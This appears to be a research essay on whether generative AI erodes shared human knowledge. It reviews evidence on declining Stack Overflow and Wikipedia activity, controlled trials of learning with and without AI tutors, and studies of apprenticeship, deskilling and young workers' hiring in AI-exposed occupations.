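Han and colleagues used a language model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions about Python, after checking its judgement against that of four people. The share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8% in the three years after ChatGPT's release, while the share of basic ones fell from about a third to 6.7%. But if Python is typical, the site receives far fewer hard questions than it used to. 15% of all the questions in 2022 would be about 200,000, and people asked only 108,981 questions of any difficulty in 2025.

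Routine questions declined first, then harder ones. Better models probably account for much of the later decline, but the people who could answer hard questions were also leaving. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced users had cut back on answering more than on asking, perhaps because fewer readers would notice a good answer. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes University of Auckland research which found that highly skilled contributors were increasingly withdrawing from such communities. Losing hard questions and the people who answer them is more serious than losing routine questions, because when someone solves a new problem with a chatbot and tells nobody, the next person has to solve it again.

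### Where the questions went

Many of the missing questions probably go to AI. In Stack Overflow's 2025 developer survey, as summarised by PPC Land, 51% of professionals said they used AI tools daily. Some questions may never arise, because the tool writes the code and fixes its own errors. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe the change as knowledge moving from public to private hands. The company that runs a chatbot can study what puzzles programmers, but its competitors and the public can't.

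Other questions may still go to people, but where they are harder to count. A programmer might ask on the public GitHub page of the software giving her trouble, which leaves a record for others. Or she might ask in a private chat group, where people still answer one another but outsiders can't see the exchange. Counts of Stack Overflow posts don't show whether a question went to one of these places or to a chatbot. The students who described their class Discord groups as nearly silent give some reason to doubt that everyone moved to chat groups.

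Reddit, a collection of public forums on almost every subject, seems to have held up better than Stack Overflow, at least at first. Han and colleagues cite earlier research that found no comparable decline there, and infer that chatbots replace producing knowledge together but not socializing online. Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, say that people are moving away from Reddit, and cite Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024). But Burtch and colleagues found no decline in Reddit's programming forums. They followed the forums for only about four months after ChatGPT's release, and a study that ended then would also have missed most of Stack Overflow's collapse.

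If Reddit's forums have kept their members, it may be because people go there to talk as well as to get answers. Stack Overflow discouraged small talk, which made its pages more useful to later readers but gave people little reason to stay once they could get answers elsewhere.

### Wikipedia's readers

Wikipedia's losses are much smaller. According to Pew Research Center, the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity which runs the site, reported in October 2025 that people had viewed roughly 8% fewer pages than in the same months of the previous year. Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise* explains that the fall became visible only after the Foundation noticed that some apparent readers were bots designed to pass as people. The Wikimedia Foundation (2026) calls the loss of page views and of visitors from Google "a structural shift" in its draft plan for 2026–27.

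Nearly 90% of Wikipedia's visitors have historically come through Google. PPC Land describes a randomised experiment with 1,065 people in which Google's AI summaries, when they appeared, cut clicks to other websites by 39.8%. Wikipedia can therefore lose readers to AI even if they never open a chatbot. Many of these people still learn what its volunteers wrote, because the summaries draw on Wikipedia.

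*Wikipedia's traffic drop* (Villa, 2026) covers 5,000 important articles in eight languages. Monthly views in the year to March 2026 were 26% lower than in 2016–2019. Views of articles on mathematics, physical sciences and technology fell by 43% to 85%, while views of biographies and geography articles fell by less than 10% in half the languages. The steeper falls in technical subjects look like the effect of chatbots, which are good at explaining theorems. Chatbots don't so easily explain why English Wikipedia's views fell the least of the eight, since English speakers have had some of the best AI products. Villa thinks AI is probably the biggest cause of the overall drop but also mentions social media, apps and changes to Google's search results, and a comparison that starts in 2016 can't separate these effects.

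### Wikipedia's editors

Readers matter to Wikipedia because some of them become editors. Christophe Henner, a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, writes in *Wikipedia at 25* (2026) that this usually happens when someone reads an article, notices a mistake and clicks "edit". New registrations across the Foundation's projects fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, while the number of edits rose by 37%. Henner concludes that a shrinking group is doing more of the work. He doubts that AI is the main cause, and points to younger people who scroll through fragments instead of reading articles.

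The Wikimedia Foundation estimates that Wikipedia has about 1.5 billion monthly readers and 273,000 editors, or one editor for every 5,500 readers. Because so few readers edit, an 8% fall in reading could do little harm if the people who stopped visiting only wanted to look up facts, but a lot if they included people who would have corrected errors.

Lyu and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT reduced editing by comparing articles it could imitate well with articles it couldn't. They had GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, write an article for each of 2,206 popular English titles created since January 2020, and measured how closely each imitation matched the original. After ChatGPT's launch, articles in their first six months that GPT-3.5 imitated well lost about 29,000 monthly views relative to those it imitated less well. They also lost about seven edits a month, but this could be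 chance. Older articles showed no clear difference in editing.

The comparison is poor evidence that editors left, because activity barely changed on the articles that GPT-3.5 imitated well. Most of the gap opened because activity on the other articles rose. GPT-3.5 was trained on text ending in September 2021, so the articles it couldn't imitate would often have been about later events, and interest in those rises and falls with the news. The result is still compatible with ChatGPT holding back some growth in readership.

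Longer-term data suggest that most of the decline in Wikipedia editing came before ChatGPT. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) analysed English Wikipedia from 2001 to July 2025. Edits peaked around 2007 and have since fallen by 55% for articles, 45% for the pages where editors discuss articles, and 78% for discussions of Wikipedia's rules. When ChatGPT arrived, edits to the rules and to discussions about them dropped by more than a fifth relative to article edits, but Reeves and colleagues found almost no lasting change in the balance between discussing and writing. Because they measured changes relative to article editing, they could not tell whether ChatGPT reduced both together.

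AI can also enlarge a public store of knowledge. Korean Wikipedia has few volunteers, and one of them built WikiVault, a tool that uses a language model mainly to translate English articles. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 55 editors used WikiVault in its first ten months, but the tool accounted for 11.1% of new articles and 27% of added text. The new articles were longer, and people read them.

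Every edit made with WikiVault carries a public label, so other editors can find the text and check it. New articles soon arrived faster than people could review them, even though the tool's users spent more of their time on review. The community organised extra reviewing and then limited use of the tool. English Wikipedia, which has many more editors, went further and decided in March 2026 to block text written by language models. WikiVault also brought in English Wikipedia's judgements about which subjects matter and how to present them. In response, Korean editors changed some of what they imported and put more work into subjects that the English edition could not supply.

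## Whether people learn less when AI gives the answers

The Korean volunteers who check articles from WikiVault need to know something about the subject. Someone who answers a question on Stack Overflow, or tells a neighbour that his beans aren't boiling, also needs to have learned about the subject first. If AI leaves people knowing less, they will have less to teach and will notice fewer mistakes, even if they talk to one another as much as ever.

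Homework is poor evidence of what people know, because AI may have done part of it. Researchers therefore compare how well people perform with an AI tool and after losing it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) describes a ten-session trial in which 69 children aged 10 to 17 learned to program, some with an AI model that wrote code. During training, the children with AI did better by 1.67 standard deviations, a very large difference. On a test without AI, they averaged 61% and the other children 63%.

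A standard deviation measures how spread out scores are. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move a student in the middle of a class of 100 up about eight places. Contractor and Reyes cite a review of 747 trials of educational programmes in which the median effect was 0.10 standard deviations, so effects that look tiny can still matter.

### Practising with AI and then losing it

The best-known trial took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave some classes a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and others a tutor built on the same model but instructed to give hints and withhold answers. A third group had no AI. About fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. During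 practice, pupils with the plain chatbot got marks 48% higher than pupils without AI, and those with the tutor got marks 127% higher. The pupils then took an exam without AI. Compared with pupils who had practised without AI, those who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower and those who had used the tutor scored about the same.

The 17% loss looks large partly because exam marks were low. Contractor and Reyes convert it to 0.19 standard deviations, or about five marks out of a hundred. Pupils who used the tutor avoided this loss, but their extra success in practice did not measurably improve what they could do alone.

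*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss in American adults after sessions of about 15 minutes. Participants worked through fraction problems, some with a chatbot that already had the solutions, so they could get an answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of these, while the others solved 74%.

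Part of that gap came from a flaw in the design. The researchers had excluded anyone who couldn't solve at least three practice problems, but people with a chatbot could pass this check without knowing fractions. In a second experiment, with a final sample of 585, everyone took a short test before the chatbot appeared, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%.

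Liu and colleagues also counted how often people skipped a problem, which they treat as a sign of giving up. In the reading experiment, people who had lost the chatbot skipped 8% of the questions, and the others skipped 1%. In the second fractions experiment, the rates were 10% and 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Skipping didn't reduce participants' pay, and some may have skipped questions because they were annoyed at losing a useful tool. The test came straight after the practice, and Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect would have lasted even a few hours.

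Programmers learning something new at work face a similar choice between finishing quickly and understanding their work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software engineers, mostly junior, to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them knew. They had up to 35 minutes, and half could ask an AI assistant for help, including the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude and employs Tamkin, reports average scores of 50% for the engineers who had AI and 67% for those who didn't. The engineers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

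The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. Engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, so they probably got more practice at it. Programmers also need this knowledge to correct a colleague's work or an AI's.

### When students learned more

Contractor and Reyes got the opposite result with ordinary ChatGPT. In spring 2025, they gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. Half the students were allowed to use AI, and about 70% of those did. On a test immediately afterwards, taken without AI, the students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the others. Some students broke the rules during this test, and excluding everyone who admitted doing so reduces the effect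 to 0.15 standard deviations.

A week later the students came back and took a second test they hadn't known about. Nobody broke the rules this time. The group that had used AI still scored 3.9 points higher, though a gap of this size could be due to chance. Its members also wrote somewhat better essays by themselves.

Contractor and Reyes explain the gain with a model in which students learn both by researching a topic and by writing about it. In simplified form,

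*K* = (*a* + *t*)*r* + *bw*

where *K* is what a student learns, *r* is her effort on reading and searching, and *w* is her effort on writing. A unit of effort on research teaches her *a*, and a unit of effort on writing teaches her *b*. The remaining term, *t*, is the extra she gets from research when an AI can explain what she doesn't follow.

Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1 and she puts 5 units of effort into each activity. Without AI she learns 10. If the AI's explanations make *t* equal to 0.4, they complement her effort by making reading more rewarding, and she might raise *r* to 6 and learn 13.4. But she can also have the AI write the essay as a substitute for her own work. Her work then no longer improves her mark, so she has less reason to put effort into either activity. If *r* drops to 4 and *w* to 1, she learns 6.6, even though she may hand in a better essay.

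The Middlebury students had equal time and used nearly all of it. Those with AI spent a smaller share of it writing and a larger share reading and searching. Outside a laboratory, people often spend the time AI saves on something else. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary pupils in which the loss in exam marks was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. Pupils who used AI but took as long as everyone else scored the same as pupils without it.

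### What the pooled trials can show

Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 earlier trials. They accepted only randomised trials with at least 50 students, a group without AI and a test taken without AI. On average, students given AI scored 0.19 standard deviations higher, with a likely range of 0.08 to 0.29. This average is better evidence than one that includes tests on which students could use AI.

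The average of 0.19 still shouldn't be treated as the effect of giving students ChatGPT. In a Nigerian trial with 759 pupils, teachers guided the chatbot sessions. The largest trial, which Google DeepMind helped run, tested a teaching feature of Google's Gemini in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. The average excludes the trials by Liu and colleagues and by Shen and Tamkin because their participants weren't students. It also omits a Brazilian trial with a strongly negative result, although that trial appears to meet all the conditions for inclusion. Including it would lower the average, though probably not to zero.

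*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies), found no reliable difference in AI's effect on learning by model version, subject, platform or course length. Analyses like this can easily miss real differences between small groups of studies. A stronger model explains things better but can also do more of the assignment, so the two effects may offset each other.

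### Forty-five days later

The Brazilian trial had the longest wait before the test. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui (2025) gave 120 business students two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in artificial intelligence. He let half of them use ChatGPT and asked the other half not to. About 45 days later, he invited them back without saying why and tested them. The ChatGPT group answered 57.5% of the questions correctly and the others 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations.

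The students with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours preparing, while the others spent 5.8. Adjusting for this cuts the difference in test scores from 1.1 points out of ten to 0.65, so shorter study seems to explain a good part of it. Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, and Barcaui didn't check whether the group without ChatGPT had avoided using it. He also didn't test the students on the day they finished studying, so those with ChatGPT may have learned less to begin with, rather than forgotten faster, which is how he interprets the result.

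Trials with medical students have not found that they learn less when they use AI. In *ChatGPT as a Learning Tool for Medical Students*, students who used ChatGPT did better on the first quizzes than students who used their school's own materials, but the groups did not differ reliably on the later test. In *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*, 44 students studied one case with a chatbot fitted to their course and another without it. They later got 84% of the exam questions right on the chatbot case and 75% on the other. But there were only two questions per case, and most students scored the same on both cases.

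### Answers, hints and explanations

These results conflict less when we consider what people asked the AI to do. Contractor and Reyes found six trials that compared people who had the same AI, some of whom researchers had steered towards doing more of the thinking themselves. The table shows how much this steering changed scores on a test taken without AI.

| What the researchers added | Difference in standard deviations |
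|---|---|
| A structured sequence of prompts, for undergraduates studying construction engineering | 0.78 |
| Written guidance on using AI | 0.22 |
| Instructions to the AI to withhold answers, in the Turkish school | 0.18 |
| A requirement to take notes, for secondary pupils reading texts | 0.13 to 0.14 |
| A tutor that guided students through a programming exercise | No clear difference |
| Written guidance, for students learning Esperanto | No gain |

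People did better with steering in four of the six trials, but the largest effect comes from a trial with only 95 people. In the Esperanto trial, the guidance led students to paste fewer questions into ChatGPT, but their marks didn't improve.

The differences are larger where people chose how to use AI. At Middlebury, the students who had ChatGPT do the work, probably fewer than ten, handed in essays 1.50 standard deviations better than those of students without AI. A week later, writing on their own, they did slightly worse than the students who had not used AI. In Shen and Tamkin's study, twelve engineers who asked for explanations or asked only about concepts averaged about 69% on the quiz, similar to the engineers who had no AI. Another twelve, who let the assistant write or repair most of their code, averaged about 33%.

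In the second fractions experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% in the group without a chatbot. But the 37 people who had the chatbot and said they hadn't used it solved 89%. They had no more help than the group without a chatbot, so they were probably better at fractions from the start. By the same logic, some of those who asked for answers were probably worse from the start. Scores on a test at the beginning didn't clearly differ between these groups, but the test had only three easy problems.

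How people use AI therefore seems to affect what they learn, but by less than these comparisons suggest, because someone who is tired or doesn't care about fractions will both ask for the answer and do badly later.

People also don't always choose the kind of help that teaches them most. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys of college students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, in which 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse after losing it. This fits the critics' premise that people ask more questions when answers are easy to get. Contractor and Reyes also mention a study of a 12-week chess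 course that compared an AI that offered tips at key moments with one that students could also consult whenever they liked. The study's title gives its conclusion that "self-regulated AI use hinders long-term learning".

Finished work may not show whether someone uses AI alongside practice or to avoid it. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 people on Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete unsupervised, and linked them to two international contests that supervise entrants and ban AI. The patterns fit the idea that qualifying rounds for these contests admit AI users who also practise and exclude those who use AI to avoid practising. In Henrich's model, other learners also need to see who is skilled, because a group keeps a difficult skill when people copy its most skilled member. They can't do this if AI makes everyone's work look equally good.

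### The brain recordings

*Your brain and ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became famous for seeming to show that ChatGPT harms the brain. In the study, 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with web search or with no help, while 32 electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The people who used ChatGPT showed weaker connectivity, meaning that activity in different parts of the brain was less closely linked. They also had trouble quoting from their own essays. Kosmyna and colleagues called the downside of relying on AI "cognitive debt".

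Weaker connectivity during a task suggests that people were doing less mental work, as one would expect if ChatGPT was writing part of the essay. It doesn't show damage or measure what anyone learned. The trouble people had quoting their essays is more relevant to learning, but a person can forget sentences she didn't write and still understand the subject.

The study is also small, with 18 people in each group. The investment writer Klement, in *Your brain on ChatGPT*, calls this its main weakness, and Liu and colleagues list the study among those with limited samples. The idea of a lasting debt depends mainly on a fourth session, which only 18 of the 54 participants attended. In that session, people who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it, and people who had been writing unaided used it. The larger trials that included tests are a better guide to whether people learn less.

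### Learning from a program or from a person

Most of these trials compare AI with no help, or with books and web pages, but the critics worry about AI replacing people. The trial that comes closest to testing this favours AI. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 194 Harvard students each took two physics lessons, one at home with an AI tutor and the other in class. The class was a strong comparison because students worked on problems with classmates while the lecturer gave feedback, according to KQED.

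Students' median score rose from 2.75 to 4.5 after the AI lesson and to 3.5 after the class, so the gain was more than twice as large with the tutor. They spent a median of 49 minutes on the AI lesson, compared with about 60 in class. A revised version appeared in the journal *Scientific Reports* as *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025).

Unlike an ordinary chatbot, the tutor used full solutions that Kestin and colleagues had written beforehand, and it took students through each problem step by step. They have scores for 142 AI lessons but 174 class lessons, so some of the less motivated students may be missing from the AI group. The test came straight after the lesson and covered only the physics, so it would not have measured anything students gained from explaining a problem to a classmate. Kestin and colleagues advise against replacing classes with the tutor. They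 suggest using it to introduce new material, which would leave more class time for group work.

Written hints from AI also compare well with written hints from people. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help. Scores rose by 17% with ChatGPT's hints and by about 2% with no help, and the difference between ChatGPT's hints and the tutors' could be due to chance. But a person who writes a hint in advance can't see where a particular student is stuck, and being able to see that is much of the reason to ask a person for help.

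AI can also work through a human teacher. In a trial in British schools, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM drafted messages to pupils, and human tutors approved the vast majority without changes. The paper raises the possibility that tutors picked up ideas from these drafts and used them when they taught without AI, which is what defenders of AI would expect. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* mentions another system, Tutor CoPilot, whose suggestions led human tutors to ask more guiding questions and give away fewer answers.

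Nearly all of these trials end with one person answering questions alone. They can show that someone knows less, but they don't test whether she can explain what she knows to someone else or measure what the person she might have asked would have learned. Anthropic says its trial leaves open whether help from AI affects learning differently from help from a person.

Barcaui came close to testing whether learners can pass on what they know. His students gave talks to groups of eight to ten classmates, but he didn't grade the talks because he didn't want nerves or speaking skill to affect the results. Each student prepared one topic and the test covered all of them, so part of the score may reflect what students learned from one another. He could have tested the listeners separately to see whether they learned less from speakers who had used ChatGPT. Researchers could also borrow the design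 of the flint experiment, teaching the first person in each chain with AI or a human tutor and then having each person teach the next. Brinkmann and colleagues have shown that people can pass on a machine's strategy in this way, at least for a simple game.

*Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, a draft paper, describes a Turkish experiment on what happens to pupils when their teachers use AI. According to FutureEd, the experiment followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils at a chain of private schools in spring 2025. Alp Sungu, who also worked on the earlier trial of the plain chatbot, thinks teachers may be using AI to produce homework and lesson plans with very little input of their own, and that the results aren't good enough. If so, pupils can lose out even if they never use AI themselves. The cause could be poor worksheets, though, rather than any decline in how well teachers know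 their subject.

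## Whether novices still learn from experts at work

Outside schools, experienced workers such as lawyers and engineers usually teach beginners in between their own work, partly because the beginners are useful to them. If AI takes over the tasks that made beginners useful, firms may hire fewer of them, or hire them and teach them less. There is fairly good evidence that American firms have hired fewer young people for jobs that AI can partly do, though economists dispute the cause. Researchers know much less about how much teaching the remaining beginners get.

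### How a beginner pays for lessons

A junior banker working on a merger fills in financial models and checks documents, mostly by following standard procedures. As she works, she sees her boss choose one model over another, or distrust a figure that has passed every check. Economists call such judgement tacit knowledge, because experts can use it but can't fully put it into words. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) argues that beginners exchange their labour for access to it. This would help explain why junior bankers put up with weeks of 100 hours or more, although, as Ide acknowledges, they may also want a prestigious employer on their CV.

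Working near experts seems to help novices learn. Ide cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues that used office closures and later return-to-office orders to examine software engineers at a large American firm. Younger engineers received more feedback when they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues, and they later wrote better code. Other employers were also more likely to hire them away.

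Suppose a lawyer takes on a trainee for a year. The trainee drafts routine contracts, and the lawyer uses some of her own working time to correct them. Then the firm buys an AI tool that can draft these contracts at almost no cost.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the trainee's routine work | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of the lawyer's teaching time | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Lawyer's gain before paying any wage | $20,000 | −$20,000 |
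| Rise in the trainee's later earnings | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Gain to both together | $100,000 | $60,000 |

After AI arrives, the lawyer loses $20,000 even if the trainee works for free. Together they would still gain $60,000, and the trainee could make the arrangement worthwhile for the lawyer by paying her a little over $20,000. But the trainee has no savings and would struggle to borrow, because a bank can't repossess what she has learned if she fails to repay. The lawyer can't rely on a promise of later payment either, because it would be hard to prove in court how much the lawyer had taught. Students can borrow for degrees partly because governments often back those loans and a degree is easier to verify than skills learned on the job.

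Training is worthwhile for the novice and expert together when the value of the novice's work (*w*) plus the novice's later gain (*g*) exceeds the cost of teaching (*c*). If the novice can't borrow to pay for training, it goes ahead only when *w* is at least *c*. Automation lowers *w*, so it can end arrangements that both sides would like to keep.

### Who teaches whom

Garicano and Rayo model how AI affects this bargain between one expert and one novice. Ide considers all the experts and novices in an economy and finds that automation can slow the spread of skill even if every novice still has a job.

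In his model, people spend the first half of their working lives as novices and the second half as experts. A project needs *N* units of routine work. Machines do *I* of them, and the expert in charge hires *N* − *I* novices to do the rest. Each novice ends up exactly as skilled as the expert she worked for. There are as many experts as novices, so if each expert in charge of a project needs several novices, only the best experts can afford to hire, and they make up 1/(*N* − *I*) of all experts.

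Suppose a project needs 10 units of work and machines do 6. Each working expert then hires four novices, so the top quarter of experts train the whole next generation. If machines take over a seventh unit, each expert hires three novices, and the top third of experts do the training. Output rises immediately, but some novices who would have learned from the top quarter now learn from a slightly less skilled expert, and they pass on slightly worse methods when they train others.

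The loss builds up over generations. If skill follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few people are far ahead of everyone else, skill in the model grows by a factor of (*N* − *I*)^(1/*k*) per generation. The rarer outstanding experts are, the larger *k* is. With *k* = 4, going from four novices to three cuts growth from 41% to 32% per generation.

Novices can't prevent this by offering to work for less, because the best experts in the model already have more applicants than places at a wage of zero. Ide interprets a zero wage broadly to include long hours for modest pay. These experts also have no reason to consider a trainee's later earnings when deciding whether to replace the trainee with a machine.

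The result reverses if AI saves experts enough time. An expert who could supervise two projects at once, with three novices on each, would train six people instead of four, and the best methods would spread faster. New kinds of work that need many novices would have a similar effect. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, but he says direct evidence on how technology changes who works with whom is scarce. He also mentions anecdotal reports that graduates are taking jobs at smaller, mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them.

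The basic model also assumes that a novice can acquire an expert's tacit knowledge only by working for her. A machine that could pass on some of this knowledge would weaken the conclusion.

### What support agents learned from an AI

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025) studied 5,172 agents at a customer-support company, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses by chat. From late 2020, some of them had an AI assistant that suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Its developers had trained it on past chats, labelled with how each one turned out and whether the agent was a top performer. The agents could ignore its suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them.

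Agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth got no faster overall and solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems. New agents who had the assistant from the start were solving 2.5 problems per hour after two months, a rate that took those without it eight to ten months to reach.

Managers decided when each agent would start using the assistant, so most of this was not a randomised experiment. The researchers compared agents who had begun using it with colleagues who hadn't. In a small randomised pilot, the 22 agents who received the assistant improved by a similar amount, but the researchers could not identify the pilot's control group and had to compare them with colleagues in general.

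A new agent could get faster by copying suggestions without learning anything, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at outages, when the software made no suggestions. Agents still did better than before they had used it. The gain was larger for those who had used the software longer, and especially for those who had followed its suggestions closely. Those who followed it closely may already have been keener to learn, but copying alone wouldn't explain why agents still did better during outages.

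*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, offers less clear evidence for the same conclusion. It reports that support agents with an AI assistant also replied faster in the later parts of a chat, where the assistant no longer operated. They may have learned something, or they may have benefited from a better start to the same conversation.

In the American company's chats, customers became less likely to ask for a supervisor. This suggests that they had more confidence in the agents, but it doesn't show that agents asked their managers for less help. Managers met each agent once a week to give feedback, and we can't tell from the change in customers' requests whether those meetings became shorter or whether managers used them to teach something harder.

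Customer support is also an unusually good setting for this kind of AI. Software records everything an expert agent writes, and the company can see whether the customer's problem was solved. By contrast, a senior banker may never write down their reasons for distrusting a figure. The study is strong evidence that AI can pass on some tacit knowledge, but the result may not extend to jobs in which experts leave fewer records of how they work.

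### Doctors who look for polyps

Novices also need experts who keep their own skills. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. This AI recognises images rather than generating text, but it raises the same question about what people can do without it.

In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, they examined 1,443 colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

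If AI caused the whole fall, doctors failed to find an adenoma in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found one. But the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random. According to the review, the mix of patients, the season or some other trend could explain the fall, and the study covered two short periods in a single country. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences between the procedures.

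*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed doctors for longer and found no lasting loss of skill. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of procedures before using AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between individual doctors, their rates before and after using AI were practically the same. The experienced doctors' rates barely changed, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%.

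The two studies could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would ease worries about permanent damage, but doctors at a hospital that uses AI only on some days might still do worse on the days without it.

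The Norwegian result for beginners is also less certain than one might expect from the total number of procedures, because three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Beginners should also improve with practice over many months, which could hide a loss caused by AI. By contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better, but it compared only six.

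### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records to compare employment across occupations, ranked by how many of their tasks language models could help with or take over. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

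This happened mostly because firms hired fewer young people, since young workers in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. We would expect this pattern if AI were replacing the simple work in the apprenticeship bargain, but the researchers only describe the gap and don't claim that AI caused it.

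The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) lists rising interest rates, overhiring during the pandemic, and remote work as other possible causes. It cites two papers in which hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after American interest rates rose in March 2022 but before ChatGPT came out.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was still about 18 percentage points after they allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The most exposed jobs had boomed during the pandemic, but by November 2022 they had returned to roughly their earlier position relative to other jobs, and they kept falling for more than three years afterward.

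Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the gap to about 9 points. Graduate jobs may have suffered for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at what degrees teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was also about 13 points in the payroll records but only 2 points in a national survey, where it could be due to chance.

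Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates were looking for work. They found no unusual rise among recent graduates compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees, even when they counted people who wanted a job but weren't searching. They did find some link between unemployment and occupations that people can do remotely.

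These results and the payroll records conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who can't get a job as a junior programmer may find work in a shop and so never be counted as unemployed, but she still has no senior programmer to correct her code. The evidence that firms are hiring fewer beginners in jobs exposed to AI is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI is the main reason.

### Less teaching for each beginner

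The amount of teaching in an occupation depends on how many novices it has and how much teaching each one gets. If a firm took on 19% fewer trainees but its senior staff spent 25% more time with each of them, the total would hardly change. If it kept all its trainees but gave them AI instead of an hour a week with a senior colleague, payroll records would not show the lost teaching. In Ide's model, trainees may also get as much teaching as before, but from worse teachers.

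Remote work could reduce both the number of novices and the teaching each one receives. Emanuel and colleagues found that engineers got less feedback when they worked apart from experienced coworkers, and SIEPR suggests that slower learning makes young people less worth hiring. So even if remote work explains much of the fall in hiring, beginners would still be losing contact with experts, though not because of AI.

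Early-career workers' accounts give only a rough idea of what is happening to teaching. *Does AI help young workers learn—or just work faster?* (LaSalle, 2026) describes a Canadian study in which 26 young professionals logged their AI use for a week and then gave interviews. They used AI to gain knowledge and solve problems as well as to save time, but this generally took up only a small part of their working day, and the effects varied by workplace. Researchers could learn more by counting the feedback that beginners receive before and after a firm adopts AI, as Emanuel and colleagues did for remote work.

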